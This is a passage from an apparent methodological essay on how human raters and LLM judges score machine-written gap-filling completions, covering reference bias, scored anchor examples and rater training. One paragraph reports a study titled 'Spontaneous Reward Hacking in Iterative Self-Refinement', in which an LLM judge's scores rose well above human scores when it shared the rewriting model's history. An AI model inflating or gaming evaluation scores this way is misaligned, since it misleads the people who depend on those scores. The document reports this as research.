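Across the eight tasks in the German data, alpha ranged from 0.57 to 0.75 for the total score and from 0.23 to 0.64 for coherence. The creative-writing experts in *Art or Artifice?* also agreed more on the whole set of tests than on individual tests.

Adding up scores lets some mistakes cancel. If one rater is too generous about the conclusion and too harsh about the arguments, the total may still be about right. A standard formula, named after the psychologists Spearman and Brown, gives the size of the effect under ideal conditions. If k criteria all measure the same quality, each with reliability r, and the raters' errors are independent, the reliability of the total is:

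k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With six criteria and an average of about 0.38, roughly the figures for the economics tasks, the formula predicts 0.79, but the actual average was 0.65. Real raters' errors aren't independent, since a strict rater tends to be strict about everything, and the criteria don't all measure the same quality. Baumartz and colleagues find signs of systematic differences between raters. Blank answers may have raised the actual average a little, because an answer that fails the check for a serious attempt gets the lowest score on every other criterion.

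Raters can also agree on a total while disagreeing about the reasons for it. If one rater answers yes to only the first two of four questions and another answers yes to only the last two, both give a total of 2 but disagree on every question. This may not matter much for ranking models, but it makes the total useless for telling a developer what to fix.

A holistic score gets some of the same benefit if the rater considers each quality before settling on a number. If the rater instead reacts to one striking feature, there are no separate errors to cancel out. Readers can't tell from a single number which happened. Analytic scores record a judgment of each quality, although a good general impression can raise them all.

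### Does splitting the criteria help the grader?

For automatic graders, the evidence is mostly negative. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, gave five language models 235 school essays that experts had already scored from 1 to 6. In one condition, a model read the whole rubric and gave one score. In another, it scored a set of smaller criteria, and a weighted formula combined those scores.

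Splitting the criteria increased the average error of all five models. GPT-4o's error rose from 11.9% of the scale to 15.5%, while GPT-4.1's rose only from 13.4% to 13.6%. The results were worse when the models judged whether a chatbot had given in to a harmful request, with GPT-4o's error rising from 10.5% to 19.6%.

This doesn't mean that people should avoid analytic scoring, because the study never tested split criteria on people. Dev and colleagues recruited three non-experts to grade 47 of the essays, but gave them only the whole rubric. A language model also split the rubric, and *RubricBench* gives good reason to distrust criteria produced that way, although a human reviewer approved these without changes. Dev and colleagues then tuned the weights on 85 artificial examples, and they suspect that the resulting formula fitted those examples too closely to work on real essays. The experts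 whose scores served as the right answers had scored holistically, so a grader that also scores holistically should come closer to their scores, whether or not it assesses the essays better.

Dev and colleagues tried a different kind of splitting on 48 biology answers, asking the models about one checklist item at a time. The error of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, fell from 26.3% to 15.5%, and the two smaller GPT models also improved, but the larger GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 got slightly worse. Dev and colleagues warn that the samples were small and the improvements may be due to chance, but they suggest that small models struggle to handle many criteria at once. Tired human raters might have the same difficulty, though this is only a guess and would be easy to test.

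The test would need few changes to the gap-filling guideline. Raters would answer yes or no for each of the three absolute criteria, grade language, content, technique and emotion separately, and then give the overall score as they do now. Researchers could then see which judgements the raters disagreed on, and whether any fixed set of weights reproduces the overall scores. If none does, the raters are either using different weights or responding to something outside the rubric.

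Seven more judgements with every overall score would have taken raters more time and added 8,442 entries to Feng and colleagues' gap-filling data. The time should increase far less than the number of entries, because most of the work is reading the passage and checking the facts, which raters have to do anyway. Collecting the extra judgements for only ten of the items would still supply 180 sets of detailed scores.

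## What the reference completion does to the scores

In Feng and colleagues' guideline for gap-filling, the reference always counts as a 4, and raters compare a passing completion with it to decide between a 3, a 4 and a 5. Raters who agreed on every criterion could therefore still score the same completion differently if they compared it with different references.

### One completion, two references

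Completion F is another invention, written for the gap in the essay on Sherry Turkle's *Alone Together*:

Turkle accepts that people need company and asks how much of it technology can supply. A message takes a few seconds to write, so people send dozens a day. Phone calls take longer, and many people now avoid making them. Someone with hundreds of contacts can still go a whole weekend without hearing a friend's voice.

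F fits the essay and has no false claims or language errors, so it passes. The real reference consists of general statements about social needs, Facebook and dating sites. F has a clearer argument and better examples than the reference, so it gets a 5.

Completion B is a livelier passage in which a lonely student opens Facebook for five minutes and stays an hour. If B is the reference instead, the same text of F gets a 3, two points lower than before, because it is weaker than B.

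A stronger reference lowers only the 4s and 5s, because 1s and 2s come from the absolute criteria and 3 is the lowest passing score. Passing completions then bunch together at 3, just as they bunch at 5 beside a weak reference. In the table below, three passing completions have invented quality marks out of 100, and each column shows their scores beside a different reference.

| Completion's quality | Reference worth 40 | Reference worth 60 | Reference worth 80 |
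|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 60 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 70 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

Only the reference worth 60 separates the three.

The choice of references can change how models rank, even when all models face the same reference on each item. On a single item, a new reference can create or break ties, but it can't put a worse completion above a better one. Over many items, however, it can reverse the order of the models' average scores. Suppose model A writes eight excellent completions and two with factual errors, while model B writes ten that have no errors but are less impressive. With weak references, A gets eight 5s and two 2s, for an average of 4.4, and B gets ten 4s. With references that neither model can match, every completion without errors gets a 3 and A's other two still get 2s, so A averages 2.8 and B averages 3.0.

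Strong references remove most of the reward for writing well, so the absolute criteria carry more relative weight. Someone who cares mainly about avoiding errors might welcome that. But the researchers should choose the weighting deliberately, and here it depends on how good the missing paragraphs happened to be.

Placing the reference at 4 also leaves only one score for anything better, so a slightly better paragraph and a far better one both get a 5. Feng and colleagues gave their LLM judges more scores above the reference. It counts as a 6 out of 10 in the prompts for language and for openings and endings, which leaves four higher scores, and as an 8 in the prompt for logic, which leaves two.

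The models determine which end of the scale gets crowded. GPT-4o, the strongest model on HoWToBench's gap-filling items, averaged 6.6 out of 10 from the automatic judges, on a scale where matching the reference would earn between 6 and 8. If the human raters judged similarly, few completions from that generation of models needed a score above 5. On C3EBench, where some references are "golden segments" chosen as the best writing in the piece, crowding at 3 seems more likely. Much stronger models might earn so many 5s that the scale could no longer distinguish the best ones.

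A seven-point scale would fix most of this. Raters could keep 1 and 2 for failures and use 3 and 4 for completions weaker than the reference, 5 for those that match it, and 6 and 7 for better ones. They would probably disagree more often about the exact score, but usually by one point.

### How the team chose its references

To check the quality of the references, Feng and colleagues had GPT-4o, GLM-4-plus and Gemini 2.0 Flash each write a text for every HoWToBench task. Experts then picked the best of the three model texts and the human original. Two experts judged each set independently, and a third settled any disagreement. In *RAVEL*, Feng and colleagues describe the comparisons as blind. The instructions printed with HoWToBench fit this, since they number the texts from 1 to 4 and refer to all four as the work of language models.

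The experts preferred the original in 1,165 of 1,302 cases. In the other 137 (10.5%), the team replaced it with the experts' choice. Experts choosing at random would have picked the original only a quarter of the time, so this is good evidence that most references were better than anything those three models could write. The evidence is old, though, and a rerun with models from late 2026 would probably lead to many more replacements.

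The two experts agreed in 96.7% of cases, but they would have agreed about 80% of the time even if they had chosen independently at the same rates, because one option won nine times out of ten.

A bigger concern is the checklist the experts used. It covers theme, tone, rhetoric, logic and format, and requires a strong opening, a profound ending and an informative title. These criteria suit a whole essay, but a few paragraphs from the middle of a story shouldn't have a profound ending. The checklist also has no item on factual accuracy, even though a single false fact is enough to fail a completion. A reference vetted this way can easily contain a claim that would earn a model a 2, as the Turkle reference arguably does.

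The experts replaced a reference only when they thought a model's text was better, so each replacement raises the standard for every model on that item.

The other side effect is that the replacement references came from models being graded, since all three models that supplied candidates also appear in the main results. If the team reused the winning text as that model's entry, raters would have compared it with itself, and it should have got a 4 unless they found an error. If the team generated a new text, the two would still share a style. Feng and colleagues don't report which they did, or how many replacements were in the gap-filling part. At the overall rate, there would be about 40 among the 379 gap-filling items and 7 among the 67 that people scored. That is too few to distort the ranking much, but using model-written references contradicts Feng and colleagues' description of the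 references as "free from AI-generated content".

*RAVEL* also gives a replacement rate of 10.5%, but lists newer versions of GLM and Gemini as the source of the candidates. This looks like another number the team carried over from the earlier project.

### Do raters reward resemblance?

Besides giving raters a standard for quality, the reference could bias their scores. A rater who has just read a reference story about shrimp and gold may come to think of it as the right answer and prefer completions that resemble it over others that are just as good.

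The closest evidence on this question is the correlation between human scores and word overlap. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, even if other words come in between. BLEU-1 counts the single words they share, in any order. Feng and colleagues calculated both for all three kinds of task, and again for a small English set of 17 tasks.

| Correlation with human scores | Gap-filling | Whole text from an outline | Whole text from a bare brief |
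|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, Chinese | 0.87 | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| ROUGE-L, English | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| BLEU-1, Chinese | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| BLEU-1, English | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

On the Chinese gap-filling task, models whose completions overlapped more with the references, as measured by ROUGE-L, got higher scores from human raters. On outline-based writing, there was almost no relationship between overlap and score. We would expect this pattern if raters treated the reference as an answer key when scoring gap-filling.

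The guideline is ambiguous for such a rater. It doesn't require a match with the reference, but a garbled example near the end describes weak responses as failing criteria "aligned with reference points". A rater could reasonably take that to mean the completion should cover the same points as the reference.

Raters who never saw a reference could produce the same correlation between word overlap and score, because a good completion and the reference both have to fit the same context. They have to use the same names, keep the same narrator and lead into the same next sentence, so they will share words even if the writer of one has never seen the other. A completion that ignores the context will share fewer words with the reference and also deserve a lower score.

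Text length may add to the difference between tasks. Longer texts got better automatic scores on gap-filling, but slightly worse ones on writing from an outline (a correlation of −0.18) or from a bare brief (−0.12). A longer text has more chances to share words with the reference, so length would raise the correlation between word overlap and score for gap-filling and lower it for the other two tasks.

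The choice of metric probably explains much of the contrast. Two writers can cover the same outline in very different sentences, so ROUGE-L, which depends on word order, finds little overlap in a text of 1,600 characters. BLEU-1, which ignores order, falls only from 0.85 to 0.65. If Feng and colleagues had reported only BLEU-1, few readers would suspect that raters behaved differently on the two tasks.

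Chance is also hard to exclude with only nine models. The 95% interval around 0.87 runs from about 0.49 to 0.97, and the interval around 0.06 runs from −0.63 to 0.70, so they overlap. The English results are in the same direction, but they come from a handful of items per task.

Even a precise correlation would apply only to the references used to compute it. Other equally good references for the same gaps could have produced a figure well above or below 0.87. *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (2020) reports that changing the references used to score English-to-German translations made the scores from every modern metric tested match human judgement better. Giving BLEU several references didn't help with high-quality translations.

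The context and the length of the completions seem enough to explain the overlap without any bias in the raters. But averages per model can't settle this, because they don't show what happens on each item. A direct test would give two groups of raters the same completions but show each group a different reference of equal quality. For the commentary on innovation, one group might see the original story about shrimp and the other a story about a different import. If raters reward resemblance to the reference, a completion about bartering food for machine parts should score higher in the group that saw the shrimp story.

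The 137 replaced references can't replace this test. A model that supplied the reference for an item might score well on that item because raters reward resemblance to the reference, or because the model is good at that kind of item, and the experts had already picked its completion as the best of four.

### What experiments on translation found

Researchers in machine translation have studied this bias in people, with conflicting results. Reviewers in the translation industry compare a translation with the source text, but researchers often have people compare a machine's output with a human reference translation instead. *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Ma, Graham and colleagues, 2017) points out that the rater then needs to know only one language, so many more people can do the work.

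Fomicheva and Specia (2016), in *Reference bias in monolingual machine translation evaluation*, concluded that this shortcut is seriously flawed because the reference strongly biased their annotators. A year later, Ma and colleagues had crowd workers rate how adequately each translation conveyed the meaning, with quality controls on the ratings. They found no significant evidence of the bias, a result they describe as contrary to both intuition and past conclusions.

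The later study doesn't refute the earlier one, because a non-significant result can mean either that the effect is absent or that it was too small for that experiment to detect. Still, anyone who cites Fomicheva and Specia as proof that references bias raters should mention that another team looked for the same effect and didn't find it.

Either result may not fully apply to gap-filling. A rater who can't read the source language has only the reference to show what the translation should mean. A gap-filling rater can also judge a completion against the context, so they should depend less on the reference.

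However, favouring resemblance to the reference does less harm in translation than in gap-filling. A correct translation has to convey the same meaning as the reference, so similarity is at least a rough sign of quality. In a gap, a completely different story may be just as good, and marking it down for being different is a mistake. Gap-filling raters also judge style, emotion and richness, where a reference has more room to influence them than it does when they judge meaning. The translation studies are therefore a reason to test for this bias in gap-filling, but they don't show how large it would be.

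### Taking the reference away from LLM judges

Both Tsinghua papers test grading without a reference, but with LLM judges instead of people. In *RAVEL*, Feng and colleagues repeated their pairwise test of the judge after removing the rubric, the reference, or the list of qualities to consider (which they call traits) from its prompt, one at a time.

| Agreement with people | Gap-filling | Whole text from an outline | Editing a draft | Whole text from a brief |
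|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 88% | 88% | 90% | 92% |
| Without the traits | 78% | 82% | 78% | 76% |
| Without the rubric | 76% | 78% | 74% | 72% |
| Without the reference | 72% | 64% | 64% | 56% |

On every task, removing the reference lowered agreement more than any other change. Agreement fell by 36 percentage points for whole texts written from a brief, to little better than chance. It fell least for gap-filling, by 16 points, probably because the judge could still read the passage around the gap.

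The sample was small. The team drew on 50 instructions per task, and every figure in the table is an even number, which suggests 50 pairs per task. If so, the drop for gap-filling was from 44 pairs to 36, and chance could explain some of it. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the drop from 46 pairs to 28 for writing from a brief.

Feng and colleagues conclude that a high-quality reference is the most important part of the judge's prompt. That is right for predicting their raters' scores, but it doesn't show that the reference makes the judge better at recognising good writing. The gap-filling raters also saw the reference when they scored. If they favoured completions that resembled it, a judge that did the same would agree with them more often, and removing the reference would lower agreement even though it made the judge fairer. The experiment gives the same result whether the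 reference informs both the raters and the judge or biases them both.

The results in *HoWToBench* are less clear. Feng and colleagues compared judges with and without references on a sample of 300, and also tried references written by three models. They used two judges, a DeepSeek model and a Gemini model, each with three methods: a simple prompt, a detailed rubric, and their own tree of weighted criteria. The figures are system-level correlations with human scores across all three task types combined.

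| Judge and method | Human reference | No reference | DeepSeek-V3 reference | o3-mini reference | Claude 3.5 reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, simple prompt | 0.688 | 0.592 | 0.477 | 0.723 | **0.756** |
| DeepSeek, rubric | 0.585 | 0.452 | 0.451 | **0.652** | 0.646 |
| DeepSeek, tree | 0.748 | 0.714 | 0.607 | **0.816** | 0.783 |
| Gemini, simple prompt | 0.160 | 0.697 | **0.730** | 0.459 | 0.380 |
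| Gemini, rubric | **0.716** | 0.423 | 0.580 | 0.469 | 0.473 |
| Gemini, tree | 0.723 | **0.749** | 0.715 | 0.528 | 0.552 |
| *Average* | *0.60* | *0.60* | *0.59* | *0.61* | *0.60* |

Without a reference, the tree method held up, while the simple and rubric methods got worse in three of their four rows. The exception was the Gemini judge with a simple prompt, which improved from 0.160 to 0.697. This contradicts Feng and colleagues' general statement that the simple and rubric methods get worse without a reference.

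They also write that human references "achieve significantly higher agreement" than model-written ones. Human references ranked first among the four sources in only two of the six rows. With the DeepSeek judge, references from o3-mini and Claude 3.5 beat the human ones under every method. The averages in the bottom row, which are simple means of the published figures, hardly differ.

The odd result of 0.160 has a large effect on those averages. Without that row, human references average 0.69, compared with 0.57 to 0.64 for model-written references and 0.59 for none. Human references may therefore have a modest advantage, but this depends on excluding the result least favorable to them, and nobody has explained why that result is so low.

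One likely reason the reference matters so much in *RAVEL* and so little in *HoWToBench* is that the two papers measure different things. Each pair of texts that a judge misreads directly lowers the agreement figure in *RAVEL*, whereas errors on single texts can cancel out in *HoWToBench* because the researchers average hundreds of scores for each model. A benchmark that only ranks models may therefore need its references less than one meant to score individual texts reliably. Another possible reason is that *RAVEL* uses a newer judge, GPT-5.2.

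The table also offers weak evidence that human raters didn't mainly reward resemblance to the human references. If they had, LLM judges given those references should have agreed with the raters much better than judges given an o3-mini text, but on average they didn't. The evidence is weak because the figures combine gap-filling with two other tasks, and because an LLM judge with a reference does more than measure resemblance.

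Neither paper tested its human raters without a reference. A simple experiment would be to have a new pair of raters score the same 603 gap-filling completions, with the same context but no reference. The guideline could stay the same except for scores of 3 to 5, which could no longer be defined by comparison with the reference. The best argument for keeping references is that without one, each rater decides alone what deserves a 4, so a strict rater may give a 4 to a completion that a lenient rater would give a 5.

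### Showing raters less at the start

Researchers can keep the reference and still limit its influence by controlling when raters see it. A benchmark from July 2026 controls the order of a grader's work in this way, though for a different purpose. Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, tested models on 615 questions from business school cases. A language model wrote a checklist for each question from the instructor's solution, and another graded the answers. To check this system, three people with experience of grading business cases worked through seven steps:

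1. Judge whether the question and the reference solution are usable.
2. Write a checklist of at least three criteria, before seeing the model's answer.
3. Read the answer and grade it against that checklist.
4. Look at the automatic checklist and rate it.
5. Look at the automatic grade and rate it.
6. Compare the two checklists.
7. Compare the two grades.

Patel and colleagues call this staged unblinding. Its main benefit comes from the order of steps 2 and 3. A grader who reads a fluent answer before choosing criteria may pick ones that the answer happens to meet. Graders can't do this without noticing if they have already written the criteria down. Steps 4 and 5 come late so that graders can't simply copy the software's work.

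The published results cover ten answers that all three people graded. Their grades had a rank correlation of 0.54 with the automatic ones. Human and automatic grades were within ten percentage points of each other 40% of the time, compared with 46.7% for pairs of human graders. After seeing both grades, the graders preferred the automatic one or called the two equivalent in 74% of comparisons.

That last figure may mean that the automatic grades were good, or that people defer to a second opinion once they see it. If they do defer, that is a reason to collect a rater's own score before showing them anything that could change it, such as a reference completion.

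However, Patel and colleagues' design doesn't protect against reference bias. The graders could read the instructor's solution from the first step, so their checklists may well repeat its points. The automatic checklists came from the same solution, so it isn't surprising that the graders found them all acceptable or mainly acceptable.

Graders who each write a separate checklist can also disagree widely. On one answer, three human graders who had read the same case and solution gave grades ranging from 0% to 100%. Gap-filling raters should therefore keep their shared guideline and change only the order in which they see the material.

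In a version for gap-filling, the rater could first read only the context and note what the gap needs, which for the innovation commentary might be a specific story about a costly import. The rater would then read the completions, check them against the absolute criteria and give each a provisional score. The rater would see the reference only after that, and would then give the final score from 1 to 5 that the guideline requires.

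The absolute criteria don't depend on the reference, so scores on them should stay the same unless the reference reveals that the rater misread the passage. Researchers could check how far each of the other scores moved and in which direction. If scores rose mainly for completions that shared the reference's content, that would be evidence that raters favour resemblance to it. If they all fell by a similar amount, the reference was probably just strong.

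Raters may be reluctant to change a provisional score, which would make the reference look less influential than it is. Comparing them with a group that saw the reference from the start, as Feng and colleagues' raters did, would show how much difference that reluctance makes.

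## Scored examples and rater training

To earn a 5, a completion has to be better than the reference, but the guideline doesn't define how much better. One rater may give a 5 for a single sharper image, while another reserves it for much better writing. *Anchor examples*, which are sample answers with agreed scores, can settle this. Raters can look at one completion that only just earned a 5 and another that just missed it. Rewording the rule won't settle it, because a phrase such as "noticeably better" still doesn't define how much better.

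Feng and colleagues do give their raters examples, but none that mark the boundary between two scores.

| Type of example | What a rater learns from it | In the gap-filling guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Reference completion | What a 4 looks like on one item | One for every item |
| Scored completions | Where each score begins and ends | None |
| Illustration of an error | What counts as a fault | Several, such as the sun rising in the west |

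Raters see no scored completions. The closest substitute is one sentence describing a response that repeats part of the passage and "may score around 2 points".

Short illustrations work well for faults that a rater can name. Dou, Forbes and colleagues took this approach further in *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, defining ten types of error for ordinary readers to mark in machine-written text. But no list of errors can show raters how a 4 differs from a 5, since a text that earns either score should contain no errors.

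### What scored examples change

The best evidence comes from an experiment on Dutch schoolchildren's writing. In *Benchmark rating procedure, best of both worlds?*, Bouwer, Koster and van den Bergh (2023) randomly assigned 36 undergraduates to three ways of scoring persuasive letters. Eleven gave a mark from 1 to 10 for their general impression, with five criteria in mind. Thirteen filled in a checklist of 15 yes/no questions. The other twelve compared each letter with five scored example letters, ranging from very weak to very strong, each with a note explaining its score. None of the raters received training. Each scored 34 letters, either about a sweet maker's promotion or about collecting Smurfs.

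| | General impression | Checklist | Scored letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in scores due to raters | 35% | 8% | 8% |
| Variation in scores due to pupils | 23% | 28% | 33% |
| Reliability of one rater, sweets | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Reliability of one rater, Smurfs | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

The top row mostly reflects differences in strictness, with some raters marking everything lower than others do. The reliability figures exclude strictness and measure how consistently raters ranked the letters. None of the differences in reliability was statistically significant. The scored letters seem to have made raters about equally strict, but there is no good evidence that they helped raters agree on which letters were better. The checklist evened out strictness just as well.

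Scored examples would help less with ranking the models than with interpreting their scores. In the gap-filling study, each rater scored all nine completions of an item, so a strict rater marked down every model on that item. Scored examples would do more to ensure that a 3 from one rater means the same as a 3 from another.

The choice of anchors can also affect the order of the scores. In *The critical role of anchor paper selection in writing assessment*, Popp, Ryan and Thompson (2009) had raters score one set of school writing samples with the same rubric. Some raters used anchors from the pupils' own grade, and others used anchors from across three grades. The two groups' scores differed in size and in rank order. The researchers presumed that the anchors caused this, rather than a general difference in strictness between the groups. If so, raters learned from the anchors what to value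 as well as how strict to be, and two teams with identical rubrics but different anchors could rank the same models differently.

It also matters which models produced the scored examples. If a team took its examples from 2024 models and then graded models from late 2026, most of the new completions might be better than every example, and the examples would not show raters where to divide those completions between scores.

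Bouwer and colleagues chose their five letters from a larger collection that panels of three raters had already scored. One letter was at the average score, and the others were one and two standard deviations above and below it. Each letter was typical of its level, and the panel had largely agreed on its score. This method produces clear examples but leaves out difficult ones, and raters need the most help with completions that fall between two scores.

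### How essay examiners train raters

Feng and colleagues write that all 36 raters "underwent training" based on the guidelines, but they don't describe the training or mention a test at the end. Large essay examinations have a much fuller routine. The US National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) runs a national assessment of what schoolchildren know, and NCES's *Training Packets* lists what each scorer receives for a question. The packet contains the question, any reading passage, the scoring guide, anchor papers, practice sets and qualifying sets. A typical programme uses such materials in this order:

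1. Experienced scorers agree on scores for a batch of real answers and choose the anchor papers.
2. A trainer goes through the question, the guide and the anchors with the raters.
3. Raters score a practice set, compare their scores with the agreed ones and discuss the differences.
4. Raters score a qualifying set without help, and only those who match the agreed scores often enough continue.
5. During the real work, supervisors mix in answers that already have agreed scores, and retrain or remove raters who drift away from them.

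Psychologists call the teaching part of this routine *frame-of-reference training* because raters learn to apply a shared standard instead of their own. It differs from training that only warns raters about common errors, such as leniency.

Rater training doesn't seem to require a classroom. *Comparing the Effectiveness of Self-Paced and Collaborative Frame-of-Reference Training* randomly assigned 66 raters to train alone at their own pace or in a group, then had them all score the same 50 essays. The two methods were about equally effective. Wolfe, Matthews and Vickers, in *The Effectiveness and Efficiency of Distributed Online...*, found no clear difference between online and face-to-face training in how many raters qualified or how well they scored, but online training was considerably faster. All the raters in these comparisons received some training, so the results show how easily a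 team can provide it, but not how much it helps.

Training can also be short. Attali (2016), in *A Comparison of Newly-Trained and Experienced Raters on a Standardized Writing Assessment*, had people with little or no experience score 20 essays and told them the correct score immediately after each one. The session was also the qualifying test. The 14 who passed then scored other essays, and their scores had about the same average, spread and reliability as those of 16 expert raters. This is encouraging for projects with small budgets, but the trainees who passed may already have been good judges, in which case the session mainly identified them.

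A short test is also an unreliable filter. Suppose raters must match the agreed score on 80% of the essays. The table shows how often two imaginary raters would pass, assuming each essay is an independent trial.

| Rater's true rate of matching | Passes with 8 of 10 | Passes with 16 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 93% | 96% |
| 70% | 38% | 24% |

Even with 20 essays, about a quarter of the weaker raters would pass, which is one reason to keep checking raters' scores during the work. Another is that their accuracy can change. *The Impact of Operational Scoring Experience and Additional Mentored Training* (2020) followed new essay raters on the job and found that on average they became more accurate with experience, though individuals differed.

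The HoWToBench scoring took two months, and each rater gave about 110 scores on average. A rater could easily become stricter over that time. As a safeguard, Feng and colleagues asked the five raters who had agreed most with the others to re-check all the scores. This would catch slips, but it compares raters with the majority rather than with scores a panel had settled beforehand. A careful rater who noticed errors that most people missed would have been less likely to be among the five.

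### Short training for judging machine text

The best-known experiment on training people to judge machine-written text is now dated. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) showed people short stories, news articles and recipes, some written by humans and some by GPT-3, a model from 2020. Each person read five texts and said whether a human or a machine had written each one, and whether they were sure.

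Four groups of 390 people took part. The first had no training. The second read instructions to look for repetition and factual errors and not to rely on grammar, spelling or style. The third practised on three texts and saw the right answer and an explanation after each guess. The fourth practised on three pairs, each with one human and one machine text from the same prompt. The last column averages the published figures for the three types of text.

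| Training | Correct answers | "Definitely" answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Instructions | 52% | 49% |
| Practice with examples | 55% | 65% |
| Practice with pairs | 53% | 53% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Only practice with examples significantly improved accuracy overall, and even that improvement was not significant for stories, news or recipes taken separately. Confidence rose by about 15 percentage points, three times as much as accuracy, so raters asked whether the training had helped would probably have overstated its benefit.

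The examples did change what people noticed. Clark and colleagues sorted the reasons given in 150 comments from untrained raters and 150 from raters who had practised with examples. The share of reasons about content rose from 25% to 50%, while the share about form, such as grammar and style, fell from 47% to 33%. That shift would be valuable for gap-filling, because a fluent completion can still contradict the passage around it.

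The small gain in accuracy is weaker evidence against training than it looks, because training can do little if a passage of a hundred words or so contains few clues to its author. Training might help raters of completions more, since they look for more definite faults, such as a wrong date or a repeated paragraph. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to assume that a few minutes of training worked. Clark and colleagues also urged researchers to publish the details of any training they give.

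Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, hired 23 people to score college application essays that a language model had repeatedly rewritten. They first tested each rater with a trial round of essays of known quality, such as one by a professional essayist and one by a pupil aged about 12. The rubric came with two scored sample essays, a good one from a well-known writing guide and a poorer one.

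Asking raters to tell a professional's essay from a child's should expose people who aren't reading properly. But almost any attentive adult can do it, so it is much too easy to show whether a rater can tell a 4 from a 5. A trial for gap-filling should consist mostly of competent completions, with a few fluent ones that contain a false fact.

In the same study, scored samples didn't stop other text in an LLM judge's context from affecting its scores. The LLM judges had the same rubric and samples as the human raters. When GPT-3.5 scored each essay separately, its scores stayed close to the human ones. With the same samples, its scores rose well above the human ones when it scored successive drafts and could see the same history as the copy of the model that was rewriting them.

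### The risk of teaching one taste

Training may make raters agree simply by teaching them all to like what the trainer likes. People start with different tastes. In a 1961 experiment described by Bouwer et al., Paul Diederich and his colleagues asked 53 readers from several professions to grade 300 texts without criteria. Every text received at least five different grades. The readers fell into five types, depending on whether they cared most about ideas, form, style, mechanics or wording. The average correlation between readers was 0.41 among English teachers and 0.22 among business executives.

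If Diederich had trained all 53 raters to grade like the English teachers, the correlations would have risen, but the data would have lost the executives' opinion of the texts, which nobody had shown to be wrong. Clark and colleagues found some evidence that higher agreement does not mean higher accuracy, since the groups whose raters agreed more with one another were not the more accurate ones.

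This objection also has a political version. *Individualism, Racism, and the Ecology of the Writing Rubric*, a chapter on American education, disputes the idea that using the same rubric for every student makes assessment fair, and connects that idea with Whiteness. Although no student's grade depends on a gap-filling score, developers can use such scores to decide how their models should write, and many readers then get the style that a few trainers preferred.

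Untrained raters also have tastes, and nobody else can see them. If a team trains its raters on scored examples and publishes those examples, a critic can read them and argue that the sample for a 5 is overwritten, whereas untrained raters leave the critic only the scores to examine. Taste matters little for absolute criteria such as factual accuracy. A false date is false whatever a rater's taste, so training raters to spot it doesn't impose the team's taste on them.

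For scores of 3 to 5, though, the objection is largely right, and agreement between trained raters isn't evidence that they are correct. The samples for a 5 should include different kinds of good writing, so that raters don't learn to reward only one. The team could also ask some untrained readers which completions they prefer, and check whether those preferences rank the models in the same order as the trained raters' scores. If the rankings differ, the training has changed the result, and the team should publish both.

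### A set of samples for one gap

The commentary on innovation, with its reference story about machine bearings priced in gold or shrimp, would suit a trial set. The samples here are invented but based on another real case. For years China made billions of ballpoint pens but imported most of the steel for their tips, until a steelworks in Taiyuan produced the steel in 2016. Most of the samples tell this same story, so that raters can see how the writing changes the score.

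This sample gets a 3:

> China used to import the steel for ballpoint pen tips, which was expensive. In 2016, a steelworks in Taiyuan learned to make it. This shows that innovation is very important for a country.

It fits the passage and has no errors, but the story lacks detail and the lesson could follow almost any story. The next sample gets a 4:

> A country that can't make a vital part has to accept the seller's terms. For years, Chinese factories made billions of ballpoint pens with imported steel in their tips. Chinese mills couldn't make steel of the right quality, so the factories paid what foreign suppliers asked. A steelworks in Taiyuan solved the problem in 2016.

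The price in shrimp is more memorable, but this version explains more clearly why the buyers had no choice, so the two are about equally good. A 5 has to do more:

> Chinese astronauts walked in space before Chinese steelworks could make the steel for the tip of a ballpoint pen. China's factories were making billions of pens a year but importing most of the steel for the tips. A steelworks in Taiyuan first made that steel in 2016. A country that has to import the steel for its pens should ask what else it can't make.

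The opening picks up the commentary's praise of space flight just before the gap, and the ending prepares for the complaint about core technologies just after it. The reference has no such link to the lines before the gap. A second 5 succeeds through its reasoning instead:

> Chinese pen makers long relied on foreign steel for their pen tips. The price was a problem, but a bigger one was that a supplier could have stopped selling at any time, and the steelworks in Taiyuan needed years of trials to make its own steel. A country therefore has to start developing a vital material while it can still buy it from others.

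The sample for a 2 needs almost no new writing. It is the passage about astronauts with "Taiyuan" changed to "Shanghai", and raters learn from it that one wrong city takes a completion from 5 to 2. It also settles, for errors of this size, whether to give a 1 or a 2. The sample for a 1 describes the commentary instead of filling the gap:

> This article explains why innovation matters to China. It is well organised and gives many examples.

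These scores are only proposals. Before using them, a team should ask several people to score the samples independently and write down a reason for each score. Samples they disagree on are worth keeping for practice. The sample scored 4, with its last sentence removed, would be good to discuss, because some people will still find it as good as the reference and others won't.

Bouwer and colleagues' second experiment suggests that one set of scored examples per genre should be enough, so the team would need about five sets for the gap-filling items rather than 67. Ten raters had 15 minutes of training and then scored letters on the same topic as the examples, on a different topic, and in a different genre. The reliability of five raters' combined scores was 0.91 to 0.92 on the same topic, 0.90 to 0.92 on a different topic, and 0.84 to 0.87 in a different genre. The raters always scored the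 different genre last, so tiredness may explain part of the drop.

Practice would take more work than the scored examples. If each of the 36 raters scored ten completions for practice and 20 as a qualifying test, they would add 1,080 scores, nearly as many as the 1,206 gap-filling scores in the whole study. Training only 12 raters would add 360 scores, and each rater would then score about 100 completions in the study itself.

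## Who the raters are and what they are paid

Feng and colleagues describe their 36 raters as "experts in writing". All have at least a bachelor's degree, and 23 are studying for a master's or a PhD. Twenty-nine come from the humanities and social sciences, in subjects such as literature, history, philosophy, journalism, sociology, psychology and education. The other seven come from engineering fields such as energy, the environment and computer science. The scoring took two months.

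This panel is large for the field. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate computer-generated text, cites a count in which 39% of papers used one to five evaluators.

### What makes a rater an expert

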